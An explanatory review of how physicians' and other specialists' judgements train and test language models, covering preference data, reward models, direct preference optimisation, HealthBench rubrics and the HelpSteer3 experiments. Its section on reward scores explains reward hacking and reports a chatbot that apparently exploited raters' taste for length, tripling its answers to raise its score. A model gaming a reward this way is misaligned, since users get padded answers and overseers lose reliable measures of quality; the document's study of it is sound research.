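# Expert human data in AI training: methods, evidence and limits

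## What is expert human data, and what is it meant to achieve?

Expert human data is material that people with recognised training or experience in a field produce to train and test AI models. It includes answers, ratings, comparisons, corrections and grading criteria. Physicians, lawyers, engineers, mathematicians and other specialists do this work for pay, mostly for companies that build large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers want the data to make the models' answers more accurate and better suited to the person asking.

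Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs an hour ago, and asks whether he should take an antacid. The chatbot lists common causes of heartburn, recommends the antacid, and ends by telling him to see a doctor if the feeling persists. A physician who reviews this answer will object to its order. Tightness that comes on with exertion and lasts an hour may be a heart attack, so the answer should begin by telling him to call an ambulance.

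She can record that judgement in several forms. She can write the answer the man should have received, which is a *demonstration* that a model can imitate. She can mark the better of two answers, which is a *preference comparison*. Or she can write a criterion that any good answer to this question must meet, such as "tells the user to call emergency services in the first sentence". A checklist of weighted criteria is a *rubric*.

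The forms differ in how much work they take and what they convey. A demonstration gives one good answer in full, but somebody has to write it. Comparisons are quicker to make because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on post-training. He also cautions that the preferred answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. A criterion preserves the physician's reason, and a developer can apply it to thousands of later answers that the physician will never see.

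Her review may also be used only to test the model, which doesn't change the model directly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes physicians who check whether answers miss important context, sound too confident or should more directly urge someone to seek care. Their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria, which OpenAI presents mainly as a way for its researchers to measure progress.

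### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model starts out as a *base model*. Developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. The model learns a great deal of medicine and law from this initial training, along with everything else, but that doesn't make it an adviser. Given the man's question about his chest, a base model might well continue with three more questions in the same style, because pages on health forums often continue that way.

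*Post-training* is the training that follows and shapes how the model responds. The best-known early account of it comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They took GPT-3, a base model, through three steps:

- Contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model).
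- Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a separate *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score according to how well people would be likely to rate it.
- The model then wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters so that high-scoring answers became more probable. Learning from scores in this way is *reinforcement learning*.

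In the last step, no person judged answers for training, so the contractors' judgement reached the model only through the reward model's estimate of it.

Training with a rubric has a similar gap. A physician cannot check every answer a model generates, so developers give the rubric and the answer to another language model, the *judge model*, which decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Those decisions add up to a score, which can be used as the reward in reinforcement learning or as a test result. In either case, good work by the physician does not guarantee a good outcome, because the judge model may accept an answer that mentions an ambulance in passing when she meant that it should come first.

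### Who counts as an expert

People can qualify as experts through a credential such as a medical licence, years of practice, or a skill proved in a test or competition. Recruiters use all of these criteria. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* lists doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers, musicians and improv actors among the people AI companies look for. Brendan Foody, who runs the recruiting company Mercor, told CBS that it hires "everyone ranging from chess champions to wine hobbyists". Chess champions count as experts without a licence, but wine hobbyists are harder to classify because the term covers both people with decades of serious tasting experience and people who just own a few bottles.

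Mercor advertises separate jobs for *generalists*, who review and annotate AI search output and look for errors. It asks them for strong writing and reasoning and an obsession with quality. Generalists can therefore be able and careful, but they lack special knowledge of the subject they are reviewing. Expertise is likewise limited to particular subjects and skills. A cardiologist knows what the tightness in the man's chest may mean, but she may not know how to word a warning so that a frightened person acts on it. Somebody who answers emergency calls might do that better.

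### From generalists to specialists

Early work of this kind required no special knowledge. Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the AI training company Invisible Technologies, described it to Fast Company Middle East as "commodity labeling", such as marking pictures as cats or dogs. When generative models arrived, workers moved on to questions at the level of high-school math and to fluent conversation in many languages.

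For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. They chose people who could spot sensitive content, ranked answers much as the researchers did, and wrote good replies to delicate prompts. They did not select for subject knowledge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, more than a third had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, so a conscientious contractor without medical training would have skipped a question that required clinical judgement.

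Their work still made a large difference. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Anyone who argues for paying specialists therefore has to show that they improve on what careful generalists already achieve, and a comparison with a base model can't show that.

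The argument for using specialists is that some of a model's errors are hard for other people to detect. A generalist can see that a poem is dull, but not that a drug dose is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining errors are ones that only a specialist would catch. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, describes the difficulty of checking as one of the field's ongoing problems. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for this problem, in which people find it slow or impossible to check every step as systems take on harder tasks.

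AI companies and their data suppliers have begun to favour specialists over generalists. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* reports that Scale AI, Toloka and Turing, which all supply training data, have turned from low-cost workers to specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the people who annotated data for its chatbot Grok, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, and announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. xAI told staff that it no longer needed most generalist positions, in a message quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour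 to Train Models*. These changes suggest that companies believe specialists are valuable, or at least that they are willing to spend money on them. But xAI's tenfold expansion was only a plan, and even carrying it out in full would not show whether it improved Grok.

The work has changed along with the workforce. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the trade in Dagens PS, describes experts writing clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answer. Lambert likewise observes that, apart from comparisons, human effort now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. That limit keeps moving. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI, constructs problems he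 is convinced no model will solve for two years. He then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour. In mathematics, at least, some specialists now struggle to write problems that models can't solve, as generalists did before them.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Besides catching errors, people hope expert data will make AI systems more *human-centric* and *human-sensitive*. Neither term has a fixed technical meaning, and in marketing they can refer to almost any improvement, so they need working definitions. A system is human-centric if it serves the needs and values of the people it affects. These include some people who never use it, as Shen and colleagues also insist. For example, if a chatbot sent everyone with heartburn to hospital, it would also affect the patients waiting behind them. A system is human-sensitive if it can notice a particular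 person's state, circumstances and vulnerability and respond suitably.

A system can be sensitive to a user without serving him, or the reverse. Software that detects loneliness in a user's messages and exploits it to keep him typing is sensitive in a sense, but it does not serve him. A plain leaflet on the signs of a heart attack serves its readers well without detecting anything about them.

Sellers of expert data tend not to distinguish expert feedback from other human feedback. In *How domain experts transform generative AI*, an article on the website of Prolific, which sells access to experts, Banks (2025) writes that "studies show" accuracy gains of as much as 30% in specialised tasks, but names no study. He connects expert feedback with "human expectations" without saying whose. He also cites InstructGPT as an example of what domain experts achieve, although OpenAI did not select its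 contractors for domain knowledge.

The general claim that expert data makes AI better for people divides into three narrower ones, and each calls for its own evidence.

One aim of expert data is to make a model's answers more correct. Researchers can test this by comparing the answers with established facts or professional standards. They should also repeat each question and vary its wording, because *reliability* means answering correctly consistently. For example, a chatbot that recommends an ambulance in only seven out of ten conversations about the same emergency is not reliable, even if those seven answers are good.

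Another claim is that the data makes answers suit the person better. The right answer can depend on who is asking, even when the facts are the same. The man with the tight chest needs an instruction he can follow at once. A woman who writes every night in a panic, though her doctors have examined her heart repeatedly and found nothing, may need something else. A model that sends them both the same correct paragraph has failed one of them. A test of this claim has to vary the person as well as the question.

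The remaining claim is that the data improves the model's values, meaning what the model puts first when good aims conflict, including in situations no expert has reviewed. This claim belongs to the study of *alignment*, the fit between how a system behaves and what people intend and value. Shen and colleagues complain that researchers use the terms "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, though they are different goals of alignment. Some of these differ in the chest-pain case. The man's instruction is to advise him about an antacid, he would probably prefer to be reassured, and his interest lies in getting to a hospital. Deciding how far a chatbot should override his request for his own good takes a judgement about values as well as medical knowledge.

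InstructGPT improved on some measures but not others, a difference that a single score for "human feedback" would have hidden. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. When users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, because it had become better at doing what users asked.

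### Why before-and-after comparisons fall short

In much of the public evidence for expert data, a developer collects specialists' judgements and releases a new version that does better than the old one. For example, physicians rated the health answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above those of older models, and the company's automatic monitors flagged possible factual errors in 71% fewer health responses than two months earlier. The improvement may well be real, but its cause is unclear. OpenAI credits both advances in its models and the physicians' work, and doesn't say how much each contributed.

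Developers change many things between versions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of expert data. Ouyang and colleagues state that a model's behaviour depends on the underlying model and its training text, the data used in post-training, and the training method. A new version may have a stronger base model, or have had more reinforcement learning on mathematics that happens to help with diagnosis. Suppose that an old version passes 60 of 100 medical tests and its successor, trained with physicians' data, passes 75. If the successor would have passed 73 with ratings from generalists, the physicians contributed two points and something else contributed thirteen. Readers can't tell from the two published scores whether the physicians contributed two points or all fifteen.

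To find the missing number, researchers need an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient of training and keeps the rest fixed. They would take two copies of the same base model, apply the same method to the same number of prompts, and have physicians supply the judgements for one copy and generalists for the other. They could also compare experts with an AI model, whose output counts as *synthetic data*. Parts of the InstructGPT work come close to this design. Ouyang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These copies did slightly worse than one trained only on the contractors' far smaller set of demonstrations, so the source of the data evidently mattered. But the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers and were more like the contractors' material than the public collections,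 and the comparison involved no specialists.

A fair experiment also needs graders who had no part in the training. If the same physicians write the criteria for both training and the test, a high score may mean only that the model has learned those criteria. Ouyang and colleagues checked for a version of this problem using raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

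Outsiders can rarely run such checks on a commercial model, because they do not know what data it was trained on. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

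## How do experts' answers and comparisons train a model?

The InstructGPT paper and the chip maker NVIDIA give the fullest public accounts of how developers gather human judgements. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent collections of human preferences that outside researchers can download.

### Collecting the judgements

Collection starts with the prompts, which determine the subjects the judgements cover. For the first InstructGPT models, contractors wrote the prompts because OpenAI's customers did not often send GPT-3 plain instructions. Once an early version was in use, customers supplied most of the prompts for comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took at most about 200 prompts from each customer. They put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so that a model could not do well on the test by having seen similar requests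 from the same customer. The prompts in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of written feedback and corrected answers, came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT.

Lambert recommends that experts compare answers written by the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and the experts' judgements should be about those. NVIDIA used a mixture of models from several companies, which suits a public dataset but doesn't closely match any single model.

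Recruits then have to show that they can do the work. OpenAI's screening test had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. A test like this works only if the people who set it know the right answers. A company that wants to screen kidney specialists needs reference answers from other kidney specialists, or it has to trust the applicants' credentials. NVIDIA's suppliers relied on credentials for technical subjects, asking for a relevant degree or experience in software engineering.

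The guidelines raters follow can change the result as much as the choice of raters does, because they set what raters should value. OpenAI had contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation, so the same person could correctly prefer different answers at the two stages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset of comparisons, has guidelines that cover such conflicts in detail. For example, if the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, raters should rank an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city above one with the right date and city but the wrong winner. Raters could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

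Raters can misunderstand even good guidelines, so developers use the first batches for calibration. Raters work on a small amount of material, the developer reviews it, and both sides adjust. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the developer expects to discard more of the early batches and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000.

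At least two people should rate each item independently, since a single rating gives no way to tell a considered judgement from a slip. NVIDIA used three to five raters per item. When raters disagree, a senior specialist can read the conflicting judgements and decide between them, which is called *adjudication* and takes more of an expert's time. NVIDIA instead kept the three ratings closest to one another, and discarded the item if even those were far apart. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese project in which different people compared overlapping groups of three answers. Their judgements can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An algorithm finds the circles, treats the answers in them as tied, and ranks the remaining answers around them.

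Filtering of this kind also makes the raters look more consistent than they were. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, removing outlying ratings and disputed items raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The last step is to audit the finished work. When NVIDIA audited *HelpSteer3*, it found that many editors who were asked to revise answers using other people's feedback had followed their own opinions instead, and it sent those tasks back. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it.

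### Learning from demonstrations

Developers train a model on demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning*. The model reads the prompt and the expert's answer, and at each point it assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the token the expert actually wrote becomes more probable. For a prompt x and an expert's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to reduce, called the *loss*, is

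loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to a token after everything before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 1% adds 4.61. The model therefore changes most where the expert wrote something it did not expect.

The loss doesn't weight words by how much they matter. If a physician corrects a long answer by changing one dose, nearly every token stays the same, and a model can get a low loss by reproducing the original. After NVIDIA trained an editing model on the corrected answers in *HelpSteer3*, the model often copied the original answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the human editors had left most of the tokens as they were. They then collected pairs of good and bad edits so that the model could learn the difference.

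A model can also get better at writing answers that people rate highly while getting worse at predicting experts' wording. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations, its predictions of demonstrations it had not seen were getting worse after one pass through the data. They trained it for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings of its answers kept improving.

### Learning from comparisons

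Suppose a woman with failing kidneys asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. Answer A tells her to avoid it because it could damage her kidneys further, and to ask her doctor about paracetamol. Answer B confidently gives the usual adult dose. Careful raters with medical training prefer A 90% of the time.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952, turns such percentages into scores. It gives each answer a number r, the reward, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

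P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time. A win rate of 90% corresponds to a gap of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that its contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

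The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

which widens the gap when the model has the order wrong or is unsure of it. Few pairs receive enough ratings to show a percentage directly. The reward model works out the scores by pooling what it learns from thousands of similar comparisons, and it can then score answers that no rater has seen.

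InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of the contractors whose rankings it was trained on. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, and those of the groups they had trained on 72.4% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

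One alternative to Bradley-Terry is a *regression* model, which learns to predict the mark that a rater gave to a single answer. Wang and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts and answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, regression scored 93.0% and the plain Bradley-Terry loss 91.5%. Giving strong preferences more weight raised Bradley-Terry to 92.7%, and a combination of both approaches reached 94.1%. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), ordinary classifiers generally outperformed Bradley-Terry models, although those tests used an existing reward model in place of human judgement.

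Differences between datasets can be much larger. Wang and colleagues cite earlier NVIDIA results on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, where reward models built on the same Llama 3 model scored below 60% after training on any of three older public datasets, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. Guessing would score 50%. The choice of data therefore matters, but the older datasets had different prompts, answers and raters from HelpSteer2, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap.

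### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to raise its scores from the reward model. Pursued without limit, this leads to *reward hacking*. The reward model has learned from ordinary answers, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything the raters saw, so the chatbot can drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise, on average over many prompts and answers, is

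r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives to answer y, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The best possible solution to the problem above has a known form:

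π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which would be very hard to compute, cancels out. What remains depends only on probabilities that the chatbot itself supplies. Developers can put these into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly:

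loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

Training thus shifts the chatbot towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, measured against where it began.

Rafailov and colleagues report that this method performs as well as or better than existing forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with almost no tuning. They leave open how well it generalises to unfamiliar prompts. NVIDIA instead used reinforcement learning for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, because it had worked substantially better in the company's earlier tests with similar data. For an employer of experts, the practical difference is that a reward model can apply their judgement, including any mistakes it learned from them, to any number of new answers.

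### When raters are wrong

Raters make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes are random or shared. Suppose tired medical raters reverse 25% of their labels at random. A now wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the comparisons, and the gap in reward shrinks from 2.20 to about 0.85. The reward model still ranks A above B, and with enough comparisons it would do so as long as fewer than half of the labels were wrong. Adding raters also helps, since a majority of three would choose A 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%.

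Now suppose that the raters have no medical training, and 60% of them choose B because it is clear, confident and directly answers the question. The gap becomes −0.41, so the reward model learns the wrong order. Taking a majority vote makes the error more common, since a majority of three raters picks B 65% of the time and a majority of five picks it 68% of the time. Collecting ten times as much of this data would only make the reward model learn the wrong order more reliably.

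Training the chatbot can then magnify the error. According to the formula for π*, a chatbot that began equally likely to write either answer ends up favouring B by odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot would give the dangerous answer rather than the other one 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops before reaching it.

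Experts are most useful in cases like this. Developers can reduce random error by paying more generalists, but that won't correct a misconception most generalists share. The usual quality checks may not help either. NVIDIA discarded outlying ratings because Wang and colleagues found that outliers in early feedback for *HelpSteer3* tended to be mistaken. That rule is sensible for general questions, but if one kidney specialist were among five raters of the ibuprofen answers, her rating could well be the outlier and be discarded. Experts can share a misconception too, and adding more of them wouldn't correct it.

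### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA recruited specialists to help build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters without special qualifications judged 18,638 general tasks. People with relevant degrees judged 4,918 tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and people who had worked as software engineers judged 8,857 coding tasks. Fluent speakers judged 8,063 tasks in 13 languages other than English. Each rater chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in a sentence or two.

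Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on two benchmarks. In RM-Bench, a reward model must choose between a correct answer and a version with an error, sometimes as small as one word. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For comparison, they trained the same starting model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on *HelpSteer2-Preference* and two other public datasets, INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference.

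| Training data | RM-Bench (% correct) | JudgeBench (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3: general, STEM and coding | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3: multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3: all four parts | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3: general only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| HelpSteer3: STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3: coding only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3 | 66.9 |
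| Skywork-Preference | 73.6 | 64.9 |

NVIDIA advertises an improvement of about ten points over the best published reward models, which had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. The fairer baseline is the same starting model trained on *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and the best results are about five points above it on each test. Much of the rest of the advertised gain on RM-Bench involved no new human judgements. NVIDIA's previous reward model, which used the older data and started from Llama 3.1, scored 70.7%, while a model trained on the same data but starting from Llama 3.3, with a somewhat different training recipe, scored 77.3%.

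The experiment does not isolate the effect of expertise. It comes closest when it compares the general and STEM parts, which used the same source of prompts, supplier of raters and set of models to write the answers. Training on the STEM part gave a score 1.3 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.8 points lower on JudgeBench, with about a quarter as many comparisons. This might be because a specialist's judgement is worth more than a generalist's, or because the tasks were different. NVIDIA would have had to give the same STEM tasks to both groups to separate the two explanations.

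The coding results suggest that guidelines can strongly affect what specialists contribute. A reward model trained only on the software engineers' judgements scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, little better than guessing, while one trained on general tasks scored 59.5%. NVIDIA had told the engineers to consider comments and style as well as whether the code worked, but the benchmark counts only whether it works. Wang and colleagues say this mismatch probably explains the result.

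A small preference in the data also grew during training. In the three English parts, the preferred answers were between 9% and 19% longer than the rejected ones, and the STEM and coding specialists preferred longer answers more strongly than the generalists did. When NVIDIA used the resulting reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot's average answer on Arena Hard, a test of difficult questions from real users, grew from about 3,000 characters to more than 10,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning exploited the raters' preference for longer answers. The chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Length may account for some of that gain, although NVIDIA's previous reward model raised the score to 80.7 with answers only 18% longer.

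The dataset leaves out the questions where specialists might have mattered most. Its guidelines required raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the woman's question about ibuprofen would have been left out.

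## How do experts' checklists train a model?

Medical and legal questions, which NVIDIA told its raters to skip, rarely have an answer key, whereas mathematics problems usually do. A program can compare a model's final number with the correct one and reward a match, and it can test a model's code by running it. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and it has worked very well in both fields. No program can check a letter about a biopsy result in the same way, because many good letters are possible and two of them might not share a sentence. A letter can also be completely accurate and still leave out the date of the next appointment.

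A rubric replaces the missing answer key, since most of its criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter names the diagnosis. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, treats an answer key as the simplest kind of rubric, whose only criterion is that the answer is correct. It presents longer rubrics as a compromise between answer keys and preference comparisons. Answer keys exist for few kinds of work, while developers need preference comparisons in large numbers, and these can teach a reward model to favour superficial features such as length. A rubric also lets developers see which criteria a low-scoring answer failed, while a reward model gives only a number.

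### HealthBench

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries, and it contains 48,562 criteria. Some of the conversations came from a language model and others from people looking for questions that models handle badly. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, uncertainty and global health.

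The median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test for Chinese medical cases. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for content a good answer avoids. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI search summaries. In its two examples, an answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria used in the paper described content to avoid.

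A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = (points for all criteria met, penalties included) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose that a physician writes four criteria for the man with the tight chest:

- +7: tells him to call an ambulance at once
- +5: explains that tightness after exertion can be a sign of a heart attack
- +3: lists other warning signs, such as sweating or pain in the arm
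- −8: suggests waiting to see whether the feeling passes

The positive points add up to 15. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance and lists the warning signs, but adds that he could first wait half an hour to see if an antacid helps. It earns 7 + 3 − 8 = 2 points, or 13%. Answer B is a single line telling him to call an ambulance, and it earns 7 points, or 47%. Because of the penalty, the longer answer scores well below the shorter one, as the physician intended.

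The same arithmetic can also rank a worse answer above a better one. Answer C explains the danger of a heart attack and lists the warning signs, but never tells him to call anyone. It still scores 8/15 (53%), higher than the one-line answer that would have got him to hospital.

Physicians can guard against this by also penalising the omission. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, and deducts 10 if the answer never recommends emergency help. The graded answer earned 7 points for recommending fluids but didn't mention calling for help, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25. The paper's calculation counts a negative score as zero.

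### Does the judge agree with physicians?

All of this depends on the judge model's verdicts, so OpenAI compared them with physicians' verdicts on the same answers. *Macro-F1* measures this agreement from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it fails. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 cases, the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.707 versus 0.681).

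But the physicians often disagreed, so matching them is not a demanding standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them. The comparison also covered only 34 *consensus criteria*, general requirements that apply to many conversations. These made up 15% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used. The comparison excluded the other 85%, which physicians wrote for particular conversations and which cover details such as the warfarin dose.

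Another limitation is that the physicians graded a fixed set of answers. This matters more for training than for testing, because training produces unfamiliar answers on which a judge model, like a reward model, may be much less accurate.

### From a rubric to an update

HealthBench is a test, but developers can use rubrics for training in much the same way. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt. A judge model checked the answers against the rubric, and the resulting score was the reward. A training method called *group relative policy optimisation* then compared each answer with the others in its group:

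advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose a group contains answers A, B and C about the man's chest, and a fourth answer, D, that meets all three positive criteria and avoids the penalty. The rewards are 2/15, 7/15, 8/15 and 15/15, with an average of 8/15. The advantages are about −1.29 for A, −0.22 for B, 0 for C and +1.51 for D. Training moves the model strongly towards D, as the physician wanted, but also makes B, the one-line instruction to call an ambulance, slightly less likely. If the model can't yet write D, C is the best answer in the group, and training moves the model towards it even though it never mentions an ambulance.

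Researchers handle penalties in different ways. Gunjal and colleagues reword a fault as a positive criterion, so an answer gains points for avoiding it. In the example, this would add 8 points to every answer and raise the maximum to 23. The advantages would stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores within the group.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics were generated by OpenAI models rather than written by experts. GPT-4o generated the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, each from a reference answer to the question. The researchers treat the reference answers as a proxy for expert supervision, but say such answers may come from stronger language models.

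One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 units, but recommends about 150 in the first four hours because correcting too fast is risky. GPT-4o turned this answer into separate criteria for using the right formula, recommending about 150 units, and explaining why the correction should be partial. The rubric would have rewarded a wrong dose if the reference answer had contained one.

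The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion and a program added up the weights, which were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The second method did better, and models trained with it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, than models trained on marks given without a rubric. It improved only slightly on a stronger baseline, in which the judge saw the reference answer instead of a rubric.

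Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that better separates the effects of each factor. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts that had physicians' rubrics and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
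| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge a reference answer, which added 7.8 points. Using the physicians' rubrics instead added another 3.1, and generated rubrics did about as well. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" marking with a reference answer, but it scored 32.0, compared with 31.7 for the reference answer.

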